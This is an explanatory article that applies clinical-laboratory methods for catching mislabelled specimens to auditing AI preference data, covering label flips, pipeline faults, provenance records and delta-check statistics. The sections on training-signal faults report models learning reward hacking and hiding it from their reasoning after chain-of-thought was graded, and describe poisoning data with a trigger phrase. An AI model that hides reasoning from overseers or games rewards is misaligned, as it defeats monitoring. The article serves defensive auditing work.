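# Auditing AI training data with the error-detection methods of clinical laboratories

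## Mislabelled specimens and mislabelled training data

Clinical laboratories test blood and other specimens for doctors. Even a flawless measurement can be dangerous if the specimen came from a different patient. Laboratories have worked on this problem since the 1970s. They trace specimens, compare each result with the patient's earlier ones, apply fixed rules that catch impossible values, estimate the probability of an error and monitor running averages.

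Companies that build AI models have a similar problem. After a model's initial training on a very large body of text, they adjust it with smaller sets of records that show which responses are good. Many of those records carry a label marking which of two responses someone preferred, and the label can end up on the wrong response. Finding such records is one part of auditing training data, and the laboratory's procedures look useful for this. But no published study seems to have tried the procedures together on training data, so the case for borrowing them rests partly on experiments with single checks and partly on analogy.

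### From test request to laboratory report

Much of a blood sample's journey happens outside the laboratory. In 2019 HSIB, the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch, which looked into safety problems in England's health service, set out the five steps that one hospital trust prescribed for its staff:

1. Fill in a test request on the electronic system and collect the printed form.
2. Take the form to the bedside, compare it with the patient's wristband, and ask open questions ("What is your name?", not "Are you Mrs Smith?").
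3. Take the blood.
4. Label the tube at the bedside, by hand if the sample is for a transfusion. For other tests staff could use pre-printed labels from the patient's records.
5. Put tube and form in a bag, which a porter carries to the laboratory.

The laboratory then checks the tube against the form, analyses the blood, reviews the result and releases it under the name on the tube. The analyser measures what is in the tube and has no information about whose blood it is.

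Wrong blood in tube, or a specimen mix-up, means that the blood comes from a different patient than the one named on the label. A sample is miscollected if staff draw blood from the wrong patient and label it with the intended patient's name, and mislabelled if they draw from the right patient but label it with someone else's name. HSIB's investigation began with a mislabelled sample. A midwife working alone in a maternity triage area, on a shift of twelve and a half hours, took blood from two patients whose tests she had requested 47 minutes apart. Both sets of tubes reached the laboratory with Patient A's details, but one set came with Patient B's request form. Laboratory staff noticed the mismatch, and a test confirmed that only one set was Patient A's.

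When a sample is miscollected, the form and tube agree, so comparing them does not reveal the error. In a case from The Irish Times' *Transfusions*, a phlebotomist drew blood from the wrong person without asking the patient to identify himself or checking the wristband. A laboratory scientist happened to know the named patient's usual haemoglobin level and thought the new result was oddly low. The doctor ordered a repeat test but prescribed two units of red cells in the meantime, and the patient received 300 ml that he did not need, though by luck the blood group matched.

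Labelling errors can also happen inside the laboratory. In *Blood tests need better labels, says inquiry*, Mok reported that a technologist at a Hong Kong hospital swapped the labels on two samples. A 73-year-old man got blood he did not need, and a new mother with anaemia had to wait for hers.

The pre-analytical phase is everything before the measurement, and estimates place between 68 and 98 per cent of all laboratory mistakes there. The range is wide, probably because people count mistakes differently, but even the low end is a large majority. These early steps are more prone to error because they depend on people who work by hand, often tired and interrupted, on wards that the laboratory does not supervise. Automatic analysers do the measurement itself, and laboratories regularly test them on material of known content.

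Many faulty samples are visibly faulty. NHS Blood and Transplant's *2022 audit of blood sample collection report* counted 23,584 samples that 179 sites rejected in one month, compared with 92 reported cases of wrong blood in tube. A laboratory can reject a tube with a missing or illegible name, but a tube containing the wrong person's blood will pass the label check if its label is legible and complete. Sürmeli, Staritzbichler and colleagues (2025) put the rate of such errors at about one sample in 1,000, which they think is too low. Their paper, *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors*, distinguishes measures that prevent the error, such as training and cross-checks, from measures that detect it in the results. Someone auditing a finished dataset can use only the second kind.

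### From prompt to trained model

Developers adjust a model with two main kinds of record: instructions paired with responses, and human preference data. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, for instance, lists both among the materials for that model's later training.

The paired instructions and responses are fine-tuning data. For example, a copy of the widely used public dataset UltraFeedback on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, contains the prompt "how can i develop a habit of drawing daily". To turn it into a fine-tuning example, a person or another model writes a good answer. The developer may then remove duplicates and run safety and quality filters. Training adjusts the model to make each piece of the answer more probable, given the prompt and the pieces before it. The model learns to imitate whatever answer is paired with the prompt. That answer could be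 bad or could belong to another prompt, but the record contains no verdict that could be wrong.

A preference pair does contain a verdict: along with a prompt and two responses, it has a label marking the response someone preferred. In the drawing example, the preferred response gives practical advice, while the rejected one opens with an explanation that an AI language model cannot personally develop habits. The label often comes from an annotator, who is paid to compare responses. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) gave 50 people a typical version of this task, in which they read a conversation, looked at two AI responses side by side and chose the better one.

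Other labels come from AI. Argilla, a company that makes annotation software, has published instructions for replicating one method, the UltraFeedback recipe. Four models answer each prompt, and another model rates the answers for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, and explains its ratings. In one record on Hugging Face, the prompt asks for a program that checks whether a country borders the Mediterranean. One answer got 2 for helpfulness because its code checked whether the country's name ended in "Mediterranean". After the rating, a script pairs the answers and marks the higher-scoring one in each pair as preferred.

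From here there are two common routes to a trained model. One goes through a reward model, a second model that learns from preference pairs to score responses. For a prompt $x$ with preferred response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$, training adjusts the scores $r$ to make this quantity small:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The difference between the two scores is the margin, and $\sigma$ converts it into the probability that the reward model assigns to the label. With a margin of 2, the probability is 88 per cent and the loss is 0.13. If the two responses are swapped in the label, the same scores give it a probability of 12 per cent and a loss of 2.13. Training then reduces that loss by lowering the score of the better response and raising the score of the worse one. Once the reward model is trained, it scores responses written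 by the main model, and further training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the separate reward model. It uses the same loss but replaces each score $r(x,y)$ with

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model gives to it, and $\beta$ is a constant that controls how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. A wrong label now pushes the main model itself towards the worse response. With a reward model, an auditor can at least examine the scores before anyone trains on them.

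### Four ways a label goes wrong

The simplest labelling error is a random flip, in which the preferred and rejected responses are swapped through, for example, a slip of the mouse or inattention. Wu simulated this by flipping between 10 and 50 per cent of the labels in HH-RLHF, a public set of 160,800 training pairs from the AI company Anthropic, and training reward models of two sizes on the result. With 10 per cent of labels flipped, the smaller model's accuracy in ranking new pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Its average margin shrank much faster, halving at about 16 per cent of flipped labels. The larger model's margin halved at about 33 per cent.

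Accuracy holds up while margins collapse because random label flips shrink the margin, but the better response keeps the higher score until half the labels are wrong. Suppose everyone agrees which response is better, and a fraction $f$ of the labels then flip at random. The average loss is smallest when $\sigma(m) = 1-f$, which gives a margin of $m = \log\frac{1-f}{f}$, or 2.2 at 10 per cent of flips, 0.85 at 30 per cent and zero at 50 per cent. Real flips are unlikely to be spread so evenly, and where they fall matters. When Wu flipped the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest margins, the smaller model reversed its preference on 40 per cent of test pairs, compared with about 20 per cent when the same number of flips fell at random.

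Systematic mislabelling is worse, because the errors share a cause and push in the same direction. The same happens in laboratories when an analyser drifts and reads every sample a little high. *Machine Learning for Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control (PBRTQC)* (Lorde, Mahapatra and Kalaria, 2024) treats such drift separately from errors that affect single samples, since a check that is good at detecting one is often poor at detecting the other. In labelling, the drift might be a preference for agreement. If annotators choose the response that flatters the user in 70 per cent of comparisons where it is no better, the formula above gives flattery a margin of 0.85, and the reward model learns the bias just as it would learn a genuine merit. Collecting more labels from the same people makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias. Wu points to research finding that bias among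 labellers can lead training to amplify sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear.

In a pipeline fault, the judgement is correct but software puts it in the wrong place. UltraFeedback had one. Argilla sorted the dataset by score and found responses with the top mark of 10 whose written critiques were scathing. The bug report *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score* (dvsrepo, 2023) explains that the rating model had correctly given these responses a score of 1 or less, which came out as a high score, sometimes 10. Argilla had narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 records at that point, while Wu reports that corrected ratings change the preferred response in nearly half of all examples. The two figures do not really conflict, because Argilla's covers top marks that clash with their own critiques and Wu's covers every example whose preferred response changes.

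A pipeline fault can also affect the reward during later training. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch misbehaviour. If training rewards clean-looking reasoning, a model may learn to leave out the incriminating parts, so OpenAI has a policy against grading the reasoning. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* disclosed that this had happened by accident in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error at Anthropic that exposed about 8 per cent of reasoning texts to the reward function for Claude Mythos and also affected two other models.

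OpenAI found no clear harm to its ability to monitor the models, though it could not exclude effects that are harder to measure. A small Google training run shows what such harm can look like. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's figures on reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. During training, signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 per cent, while talk of hacking in the reasoning fell by 61 per cent. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the reward calculation, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the misplaced reward is the likely cause.

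Training data can also be poisoned, meaning that someone altered or inserted records on purpose to change what the trained model does. An annotator could slip a rare phrase into a few hundred prompts and mark the harmful response as the better one each time. The trained model might then behave well on every ordinary prompt and badly whenever the phrase appears. Unlike a tired midwife who makes a mistake, a saboteur will choose errors that get past the checks. The closest laboratory equivalent is probably in drug testing, where people doctor their own urine samples.

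### What corresponds to what

The table below matches the parts of the two systems by analogy, to help decide which laboratory procedures are worth trying. No experiment has established the analogy, and half of the rows are weak matches.

| In the laboratory | In training data | How good is the match? |
|---|---|---|
| Specimen | The record: a prompt with its response or responses | Good. Both pass through many hands and systems before anyone uses them. |
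| Name on the tube | The label that marks one response as preferred | Good for label flips and pipeline faults. A fine-tuning example has no such label, only the pairing of a response with a prompt. |
| Patient | The judgement that the annotator or rating model actually made | Weak. A patient can give a second sample. A judgement may leave no other trace. |
| Measured substance | The quality that the label should capture, such as helpfulness | Weak. Haemoglobin has a unit and an accepted way to measure it. Helpfulness has neither. |
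| Earlier result | An earlier label on the same pair, or labels on similar pairs | Weak. Many pairs have only one label, and a similar pair is still a different pair. |
| Report | The dataset that goes into training | Partial. A doctor reads one report and may doubt it. Training blends all the records into one model. |

The patient row causes the most trouble. When a laboratory doubts a blood sample, someone can draw another from the patient. The blood came from one particular person, whatever the label says, so a fresh sample will usually settle the matter. An auditor who doubts a preference label might hope to do the same by going back to the annotator.

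Wu's experiment suggests that this will often fail. Each participant compared 20 pairs of responses. For four of them, the next page presented the rejected response as the participant's choice and asked for reasons. Participants did not object in 91 per cent of these 200 trials. One had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then saw the other response, which called Lucifer a planet, and praised it as "specific and accurate". Wu counted a swap as noticed only if the written reasons mentioned it. By a broader measure, 40 per cent of participants showed some awareness that something was wrong. That awareness matters for psychology but less for an audit, because the dataset does not include doubts that participants didn't write down.

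There may also be no correct answer to recover. Wu's participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50. The dataset's own researchers and annotators had agreed on 63 per cent. Some of the disagreement must come from carelessness, but some comes from people wanting different things. *Helpful or Safe?*, a study of UltraFeedback, shows this with responses where helpfulness and safety conflict. An annotator who must give a single label has to choose between the two values, and another annotator could reverse the label without making a mistake.

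Mislabelled training data most resembles a mislabelled specimen when the label doesn't match the judgement it was meant to record. The UltraFeedback bug is a near-perfect example, because the written critique preserved the judgement that the score recorded incorrectly. The comparison is weakest when the judgement itself is in dispute.

### Counting what a check finds

A check on either kind of record raises a flag, a signal that the record needs review. A flag does not say that the record is wrong. To describe how good a check is, laboratories compare its flags with the truth. Here are invented counts for a check on 10,000 preference pairs, of which 100 have a wrong label:

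| | Label is wrong | Label is correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check flags the pair | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Check leaves it alone | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of wrong records that the check flags, here 80 of 100, or 80 per cent. Specificity is the share of correct records that it leaves alone, here 9,405 of 9,900, or 95 per cent. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged records that are wrong, here only 80 of 575, or 14 per cent, so a reviewer would open about seven flagged records to find one error. If only 10 of the 10,000 records were wrong, the same check would flag about 8 of them and about 500 correct records, and its positive predictive value would drop below 2 per cent.

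A real laboratory example shows the opposite pattern. Lorde and colleagues describe a rule for spotting blood samples with falsely high glucose, which can happen when sugary fluid from a patient's drip gets into the tube. The rule raised no false alarms, so its specificity was 100 per cent, but it found only 14 of 43 contaminated samples, a sensitivity of 33 per cent. Among contaminated samples with extremely high glucose, above 44 millimoles per litre, it found 14 of 19, or 74 per cent. The rule caught the same 14 samples in both counts, and its sensitivity was higher in the second only because that count included fewer contaminated samples.

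All three measures require someone to know which records are wrong. To judge whether a blood sample was contaminated, experts could check the patient's other results, any diagnosis of diabetes and the record of drips. But when sensible people disagree about a preference pair, nobody can say whether its label is wrong, so it can't be assigned to a column of the table.

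## Recording where each label came from

Finding a wrong label that is already in a dataset requires weighing evidence, and there may not be enough of it. Hospitals try to avoid this problem by preventing mix-ups at the bedside, while the patient can still give their name. Similarly, labelers can record how they made each label when they make it. An auditor can then check the dataset against that record, often without having to judge which response is better.

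### Electronic identification at the bedside

Staff should identify a patient by at least two details, such as name and date of birth, and label the tube in the patient's presence. *Errors within the total laboratory testing process* cites observations in which phlebotomists did not follow identification guidelines in up to 16 per cent of cases.

Electronic systems rely less on memory and handwriting. Typically a nurse scans the barcode on the patient's wristband, and the system prints a label for that patient on the spot. Outpatients have no wristband, so the hospital in *Reduction in Hospital-Wide Clinical Laboratory Specimen Identification Errors following Process Interventions* used their health insurance cards. A machine prepared a box of labelled tubes for each patient, and staff scanned the card and then the work list in the box. The screen showed an "O" if they matched and an "X"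 if they didn't. The same paper reports that errors in one emergency department fell from 64 to 14, or from 0.0151 to 0.0033 per cent, after the department began using barcodes.

Kaufman, Dinh and colleagues, in *Electronic patient identification for sample labeling reduces wrong blood in tube errors*, compared 16 hospital sites that identified patients manually with four that did so electronically for at least some samples. About one sample in 3,046 held the wrong patient's blood at the manual sites, and one in 14,606 at the electronic ones. These rates are estimates because laboratories usually detect a mix-up when the blood group doesn't match the patient's record, so they can miss a swap between two patients with the same group. The hospitals may also have differed in other ways, so electronic identification might not account for all of the fivefold difference.

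The benefit of electronic identification also seems to depend on where the sample is collected. Dunbar, Delaney and colleagues (2021), in *Emergency departments are higher-risk locations for wrong blood in tube errors*, collected data from 39 hospitals in nine countries. Emergency departments with electronic identification had an estimated 0.66 mix-ups per 10,000 samples, compared with 2.08 in those without it. In outpatient clinics, mix-ups were rare and electronic identification made no significant difference.

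Scanners don't help when people work around them. Dunbar and Kaufman (2022), in *Factors associated with wrong blood in tube errors*, classified the causes of the 260 mix-ups for which they had enough detail. In 43 of these, staff had skipped the electronic system or used it incorrectly, for example by scanning a wristband that was not on the patient. A scan establishes only which barcode the device read. The systems also had faults. One kept a patient's details on the handheld device after staff had stopped partway through the collection.

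Electronic labelling is also far from universal. SHOT, the United Kingdom's scheme for reporting transfusion errors, received a record 992 reports of wrong blood in tube for 2025. Staff had written the label by hand in 804 of the 932 reports that gave the labelling method (Rosa, Bolton-Maggs and Molloy 2026, *Near Miss*). These counts don't give an error rate for either method, because the total numbers of handwritten and electronic labels are missing. Sürmeli and colleagues attribute the slow spread of electronic systems to their cost and the time needed to install and maintain them.

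Later checks find fewer errors when prevention works. Laboratories introduced the delta check to catch misidentified specimens. It flags a result that differs from the patient's previous one by more than a set limit. Kampfrath (2017), in *Delta Checks Checkup*, writes that wristbands and barcodes have made misidentified specimens so much rarer that many laboratories are revising or questioning their delta check limits. The real faults that delta checks now find are most often badly drawn samples, such as those contaminated with fluid from an IV drip.

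The invented check from the previous section has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent. About one of its flags in 190 would point to a real mix-up at the manual sites' error rate, and about one in 910 at the electronic sites' lower rate. An auditor of a well-run labelling operation should expect the same decline in the share of flags that point to real errors. Reviewers who open hundreds of flagged records for each error may stop looking carefully.

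### A provenance record for one preference pair

Provenance is the record of who or what produced an item of data, when, under which instructions, and what has happened to it since. The table shows what such a record could contain for the pair about developing a habit of drawing. Its design is modeled on the tube label and the request form, and the values are invented.

| Field | Example | Faults an auditor can find with it |
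|---|---|---|
| Record identifier | pair-004217 | Lost or duplicated records, and labels joined to the wrong pair |
| Content hashes | practical advice: 7c1e; disclaimer about AI: b942 | Text that changed after labelling |
| Annotator or labelling model | annotator 31, or a model's name and exact version | Errors that cluster in one person or one model version |
| Instruction version | guidelines 2.3 | Labels made under an outdated or ambiguous rule |
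| Batch | 12 May, upload 4, interface build 118 | Faults that began with a software release or a delivery |
| Order shown and choice made | left b942, right 7c1e; chose right | Label flips caused by software, and annotators who favour one side |
| Later transformations | each script or edit, with the value before and after | Errors from conversion, filtering or correction |

A content hash is a short code that a program computes from a text. Changing even a comma produces a different code, so the hash works as a barcode for the response. In the example, the annotator chose the response on the right, which was 7c1e, so the finished dataset should list 7c1e as preferred. If it lists b942, something swapped the two after the annotator chose. The auditor can find this label flip without reading the responses, and a script can make the same comparison for every pair in the dataset.

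Like two patient identifiers, the record identifier and the hash each catch errors that the other misses. If a script sorts the labels but not the responses, every identifier may still look valid even though the labels are next to the wrong text. The hashes will reveal the mismatch. Two labels on the same pair have identical text and therefore identical hashes, so the record identifiers are needed to tell them apart.

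Recording where a label came from won't catch an annotator who meant to click left but clicked right. The record will contain the wrong choice, just as the form and the tube's label will match when a phlebotomist draws blood from the wrong patient. These records also don't help if someone falsifies them, which calls for the stricter chain of custody used in drug testing.

The log of transformations needs the most care, because corrections can cause errors too. Rosa and colleagues describe a midwife who registered a pregnant woman under another patient's hospital number. The two women shared a first name, a surname and a year of birth. The midwife noticed that the full dates of birth differed, assumed a clerical error, and amended the details, including those in earlier records. The laboratory discovered the mix-up only because the new sample's blood group didn't match the earlier one.

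A script meant to repair a dataset can overwrite thousands of records at once, so the log should add each new value and keep the old one. People discovered UltraFeedback's inflated scores because the dataset still had the written critiques next to them. If it had also kept the rating model's raw output beside each converted score, comparing the two would have shown that a 1 had become a 10.

An auditor deciding what to do with a record whose provenance is incomplete can look to transfusion laboratories, which reject samples for even minor labelling faults. Kaufman and colleagues found that such faults were a sign of careless collection. They had 18 laboratories determine the blood group of 2,844 samples that the laboratories had rejected. After correction for silent errors, about one in 28 held the wrong patient's blood, roughly a hundred times the rate among accepted samples at the manual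 sites.

Missing provenance may be a similar warning sign for preference labels, though no one appears to have tested this. A developer could test it fairly cheaply by relabelling a few hundred complete and a few hundred incomplete records and comparing how many labels change in each group. The provenance fields are easy to save during labelling. Someone who later receives only the prompts, responses and labels can still compute hashes, but cannot reconstruct the order in which the responses appeared on screen or the instructions in force that day.

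### When a second label confirms the first

A transfusion of the wrong blood group can kill. In Britain, if the laboratory has no earlier blood group on file for a patient, a second sample must therefore confirm the first before the patient receives group-matched blood, with exceptions for emergencies. North Bristol NHS Trust's *Blood Transfusion Two Sample Rule* traces this requirement to 2012 guidance issued in response to 386 mix-ups reported in 2010.

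Until 2016 the AABB, the standards body for American blood banks, allowed them the easier option of testing the same sample twice. A repeat test can expose a mistake in the laboratory, but if the tube contains someone else's blood, the repeat will give the same wrong group. The AABB now accepts a retest only where staff verify the patient's identity with an electronic or similarly validated system. Dunbar, Delaney and colleagues cite a review of 80 deaths from incompatible transfusions reported in the United States between 2000 and 2019. Wrong blood in tube caused 21 of the deaths, all in places that did not require a comparison with an earlier blood group or a second sample.

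The second sample must also come from a separate visit to the patient. SHOT (2018) advises taking it at a different time, ideally by a different person, because two tubes filled together would share any mistake. It describes a man in his sixties who received four units of group A blood during heart surgery. Two weeks later he was in critical care with failing kidneys, and a new sample showed that he was group O. The sample taken before surgery had come from another patient. Hospital policy required a second sample, but nobody had taken it.

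Bolton-Maggs, Molloy and Carter-Graham (2024) report in *Near Miss* that, of 826 mix-ups in 2022 at hospitals with a two-sample policy, the policy exposed 317 (38 per cent). In 110 cases the second sample was the wrong one, so a mismatch proves there is an error but doesn't show which sample is wrong.

The same chapter cites a survey of 209 emergency doctors, of whom 136 admitted having taken both samples at once and written different times on them. They usually did this because the case was urgent or the patient's veins were difficult. Gopee and Morton, two doctors in Birmingham, describe multiple mix-ups at their hospital after junior doctors did the same, though the records showed two independent samples for each patient.

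Second labels on preference pairs can fail in the same way. Suppose a pair has a correct answer and each label is wrong with probability $e$. If the errors are independent, both labels are wrong with probability $e^2$. Now suppose that a shared fault makes both labels wrong with probability $c$, and that otherwise each goes wrong independently with probability $u$. Then

$$P(\text{one given label wrong}) = c + (1-c)u, \qquad P(\text{both wrong}) = c + (1-c)u^2$$

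Suppose each item has two labels, and 5 per cent of labels are wrong. If the errors are independent, the two labels agree on 90.5 per cent of pairs, and only 0.3 per cent of those agreed labels are wrong. If a shared fault accounts for four of the five percentage points, the labels agree on 98 per cent of pairs, but 4.1 per cent of the agreed labels are wrong. Adding a second label then does little to remove errors, and the higher agreement makes the dataset look cleaner.

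An interface bug is the clearest example of a shared fault. If the program saves "left" whenever someone clicks right, two careful annotators, or even a hundred, will have matching but wrong labels. Shared instructions can cause subtler errors. If the guidelines reward detail, both annotators may choose a long answer with a mistake in it over a short correct one. Asking the same labelling model twice is like testing the same tube twice. It shows how much the model's answers vary by chance, but not whether they are consistently biased. Even two different models may share a bias if one learned from the other's output.

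An auditor can use provenance records to check whether two labels came from different annotators or models, and from different builds of the interface. Instructions are harder to vary, because if the second annotator works from different guidelines, a disagreement may only reflect that difference. It is probably best to keep the instructions the same when looking for slips and software faults, and to change them when the instructions themselves may be at fault. Disagreements need careful interpretation in any case, given that Wu's participants matched the existing labels only 56 per cent of the time.

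### Tracing where a training signal goes

During later training, programs also produce rewards and penalties, which can be applied in the wrong place even when every label is correct. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng quotes figures from this run, in which the share of unmentioned shortcuts more than tripled. The run was not part of any production model.

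Someone reading records from that run one at a time would have had little chance of noticing the fault, because it was in the connection between the reasoning and the penalty, which no single record shows. Each record would contain a task, some reasoning, a solution and a score. Reasoning that didn't mention a shortcut would look normal, since most honest reasoning doesn't mention one either. Where the reasoning did mention a shortcut, a low score would look right because the solution deserved one. Finding a few unmentioned shortcuts would not have proved there was a fault, since they had occurred from the beginning.

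For every reward and penalty, the developer would list which text the scoring program receives, which version of the program is running and which training runs use it. In Google's case, the entry for the shortcut penalty would have shown that the scoring program received the reasoning, and a reviewer could have objected before training began. An engineer can also test whether the program reads the reasoning by scoring one solution several times with different reasoning attached. If the score changes with the reasoning, the program must be reading it.

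Anthropic's experience suggests that such a list would be worth the effort. Redwood Research notes that the error which exposed Claude Mythos's reasoning to the reward function went unnoticed for a long time. A separate, earlier error had done the same to Claude Opus 4.6 in fewer training episodes. The list would have to come from the running code, because the design documents would show the connections that the engineers intended, and at both companies those were fine.

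## Comparing a record with earlier or similar records

When a phlebotomist draws blood from the wrong person, the provenance record still looks right, but the test result may reveal the error. In the Irish case, it did so because a scientist remembered the patient's usual haemoglobin level. The delta check compares new results with old ones for every patient who has an earlier result on file. To do the same for a preference label, an auditor must first decide what counts as the label's earlier result, and no candidate is as good as a patient's own history.

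### The delta check since 1974

*Use of Delta Checks* (Yenice, 2017) traces the delta check to a proposal by Lindberg in 1967. Nosanchuk and Gottman used it in 1974, comparing results by hand to find misidentified specimens. *Patients as their own controls* (Ladenson, 1975) describes a computer that made these comparisons for every test in the chemistry laboratory of a 1,200-bed hospital. After 22 months, Ladenson concluded that misidentified specimens were a serious problem and that the other quality controls in use did not detect the errors that the delta check found.

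The rule has stayed much the same since then, but laboratories measure the change between a patient's results in different ways. Lenicek Krleza, Honovic and colleagues (2019) list four in *Post-analytical laboratory work*, using the example of a patient whose creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, rises from 80 to 100 micromoles per litre in four days.

| Version | Calculation | Example |
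|---|---|---|
| Absolute difference | new result − previous result | 20 µmol/L |
| Percentage change | difference ÷ previous result × 100 | 25% |
| Rate of change | difference ÷ days between the tests | 5 µmol/L per day |
| Percentage rate of change | percentage change ÷ days between the tests | 6.25% per day |

Whether to limit the absolute or the percentage change between results depends on the substance. Rimac, Vlašić Tanasković and colleagues (2025), in *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics of the Croatian Society*, suggest absolute differences for salts such as sodium, which the body keeps within a narrow range, and percentages for enzymes, which can change much more. A change can exceed one kind of limit but not the other. One laboratory, described in *Establishment and application of autoverification system for HbA1c testing*, compared an absolute limit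 of 0.5 percentage points with a relative limit of 8.5 per cent for HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the past few months that is given in per cent. A rise from 9.0 to 9.6 exceeds the absolute limit, but it is a relative change of only 6.7 per cent. For 1,618 patients, the change exceeded only the absolute limit.

Rates of change seem a poor choice for finding mix-ups, though they help a doctor judge how fast a patient's kidneys are failing. The difference between two people's blood doesn't grow with the time between tests. Suppose a swapped sample makes creatinine appear to rise by 40 per cent. A check with a limit of 10 per cent per day flags the swap if the previous test was two days ago, but not if it was ten days ago.

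The laboratory must also decide how old the previous result may be. Rimac and colleagues advise a limit of two to five days for routine chemistry in hospitals, where illness and treatment can change a result quickly, and a much longer one in primary care. A shorter limit makes the comparison fairer but leaves more patients without a recent enough result to compare.

Someone still has to act on a flag. In a case that Yenice describes, someone drew a patient's sample from the wrong person, and delta checks flagged several of the chemistry and haematology results. Staff telephoned the ward about one of them, a nurse acknowledged the call, and the laboratory released the results. The patient, who had no earlier blood group on file, then received two units of blood and had a transfusion reaction.

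### How large a change deserves a flag

Even correct results from the same healthy person will differ a little, because analysers are slightly imprecise and the level of a substance in the body varies around its usual value. Laboratories express each kind of variation as a coefficient of variation, the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean. $CV_A$ is the coefficient for the analyser, and $CV_I$ is the coefficient for variation within an individual.

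If the two are independent, their variances add, so a single result varies with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{CV_A^2 + CV_I^2}$. A change involves two results that each vary by this much. Its variance is therefore twice as large and its standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$ times as large. The last step is to choose how many standard deviations to allow before raising a flag. This number is $z$, and the result is the reference change value (RCV), the smallest difference that measurement error and normal biological variation are unlikely to explain:

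$$\text{RCV} = \sqrt{2} \times z \times \sqrt{CV_A^2 + CV_I^2}$$

If the variation follows a bell curve, setting $z = 1.96$ flags 5 per cent of correct pairs from stable patients, and setting $z = 2.58$ flags 1 per cent.

Yilmaz, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Moving percentage of failed delta checks*, applied the formula to creatinine at a large hospital in Ankara. Their four analysers had a combined $CV_A$ of 2.5 per cent. They took a $CV_I$ of 4.7 per cent from Carobene, Marino and colleagues, in *The EuBIVAS project*, who had drawn blood from 91 healthy adults for ten consecutive weeks. At $z = 1.96$ these figures give

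$$\sqrt{2} \times 1.96 \times \sqrt{2.5^2 + 4.7^2} = 14.8 \text{ per cent}$$

so a patient whose last result was 80 would get a flag above about 92 or below about 68. Yilmaz and colleagues wanted fewer false alarms and used $z = 2.58$, which raised the limit to 19 per cent. Different inputs also move it. Hong, Cho and colleagues (2020), in *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks*, had a less precise measurement and an older, higher estimate of $CV_I$. Their limit for creatinine at $z = 1.96$ was 20.8 per cent.

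A limit of 19 per cent should flag about one correct result in 100. In Ankara it flagged 17 in 100, although nobody had added any errors to the data. The formula describes healthy people whose condition is stable, while hospital patients are ill and receive drips and drugs meant to change their results. Hong and colleagues found the same problem in Seoul, where the 99 per cent limit flagged 8.2 per cent of creatinine results from inpatients. The hospital's own, wider limits, a rise of 50 per cent or a fall of about 36 per cent, flagged 2.1 per cent. The formula can work well for a substance whose level changes slowly. The HbA1c laboratory's limit of 8.5 per cent came from the same calculation at $z = 2.58$, and 1.2 per cent of results exceeded it, close to the expected 1 per cent.

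Hong and colleagues tried to reduce the flags by ignoring any pair in which both results were in the normal range. For cholesterol in inpatients this cut the share of flagged results from 13.2 to 2.3 per cent. However, the check then cannot detect a swap between two people with normal cholesterol. They had no record of which samples were mixed up, so their figures don't measure how many errors the narrower rule would miss.

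A laboratory can also set limits from the changes it actually sees. Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro (2021), in *Estimation of change limits (deltacheck) in clinical laboratory*, collected a year of results from inpatients in Barcelona and set the limits so that 5 per cent of changes fell below and 5 per cent above. For creatinine, the limits were a fall of 25 per cent and a rise of 40 per cent. Such limits allow for changes caused by illness and treatment. But by design they flag 10 per cent of the changes for each substance, however many errors there are, and real mix-ups in the year's data would widen them.

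### Why some substances reveal a swap better than others

A delta check can detect a mix-up only if the other person's result differs enough. The best substances should therefore be stable within each person and vary widely between people. Laboratories measure this with the index of individuality, which is $CV_I$ divided by $CV_G$, the variation between people's usual levels. A common rule of thumb is to use substances with an index below 0.6.

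The effect is easy to calculate in an idealised case. Assume bell-shaped variation, stable patients and no measurement error. The difference between two results from one person then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,CV_I$. If the second result comes from someone else, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}\sqrt{CV_I^2 + CV_G^2}$. With the limit at $z = 1.96$, the chance that the check flags a swap is

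$$P\left(|Z| > \frac{1.96\,CV_I}{\sqrt{CV_I^2 + CV_G^2}}\right)$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. The last column below applies this formula to variation figures that Rimac and colleagues list.

| Substance or property | $CV_I$ (%) | $CV_G$ (%) | Index of individuality | Swaps flagged in the idealised case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of red blood cells (MCV) | 0.8 | 3.9 | 0.21 | 69% |
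| Creatinine | 4.4 | 16.2 | 0.27 | 61% |
| Potassium | 3.9 | 5.3 | 0.74 | 25% |
| Total bilirubin | 20.2 | 24.6 | 0.82 | 21% |

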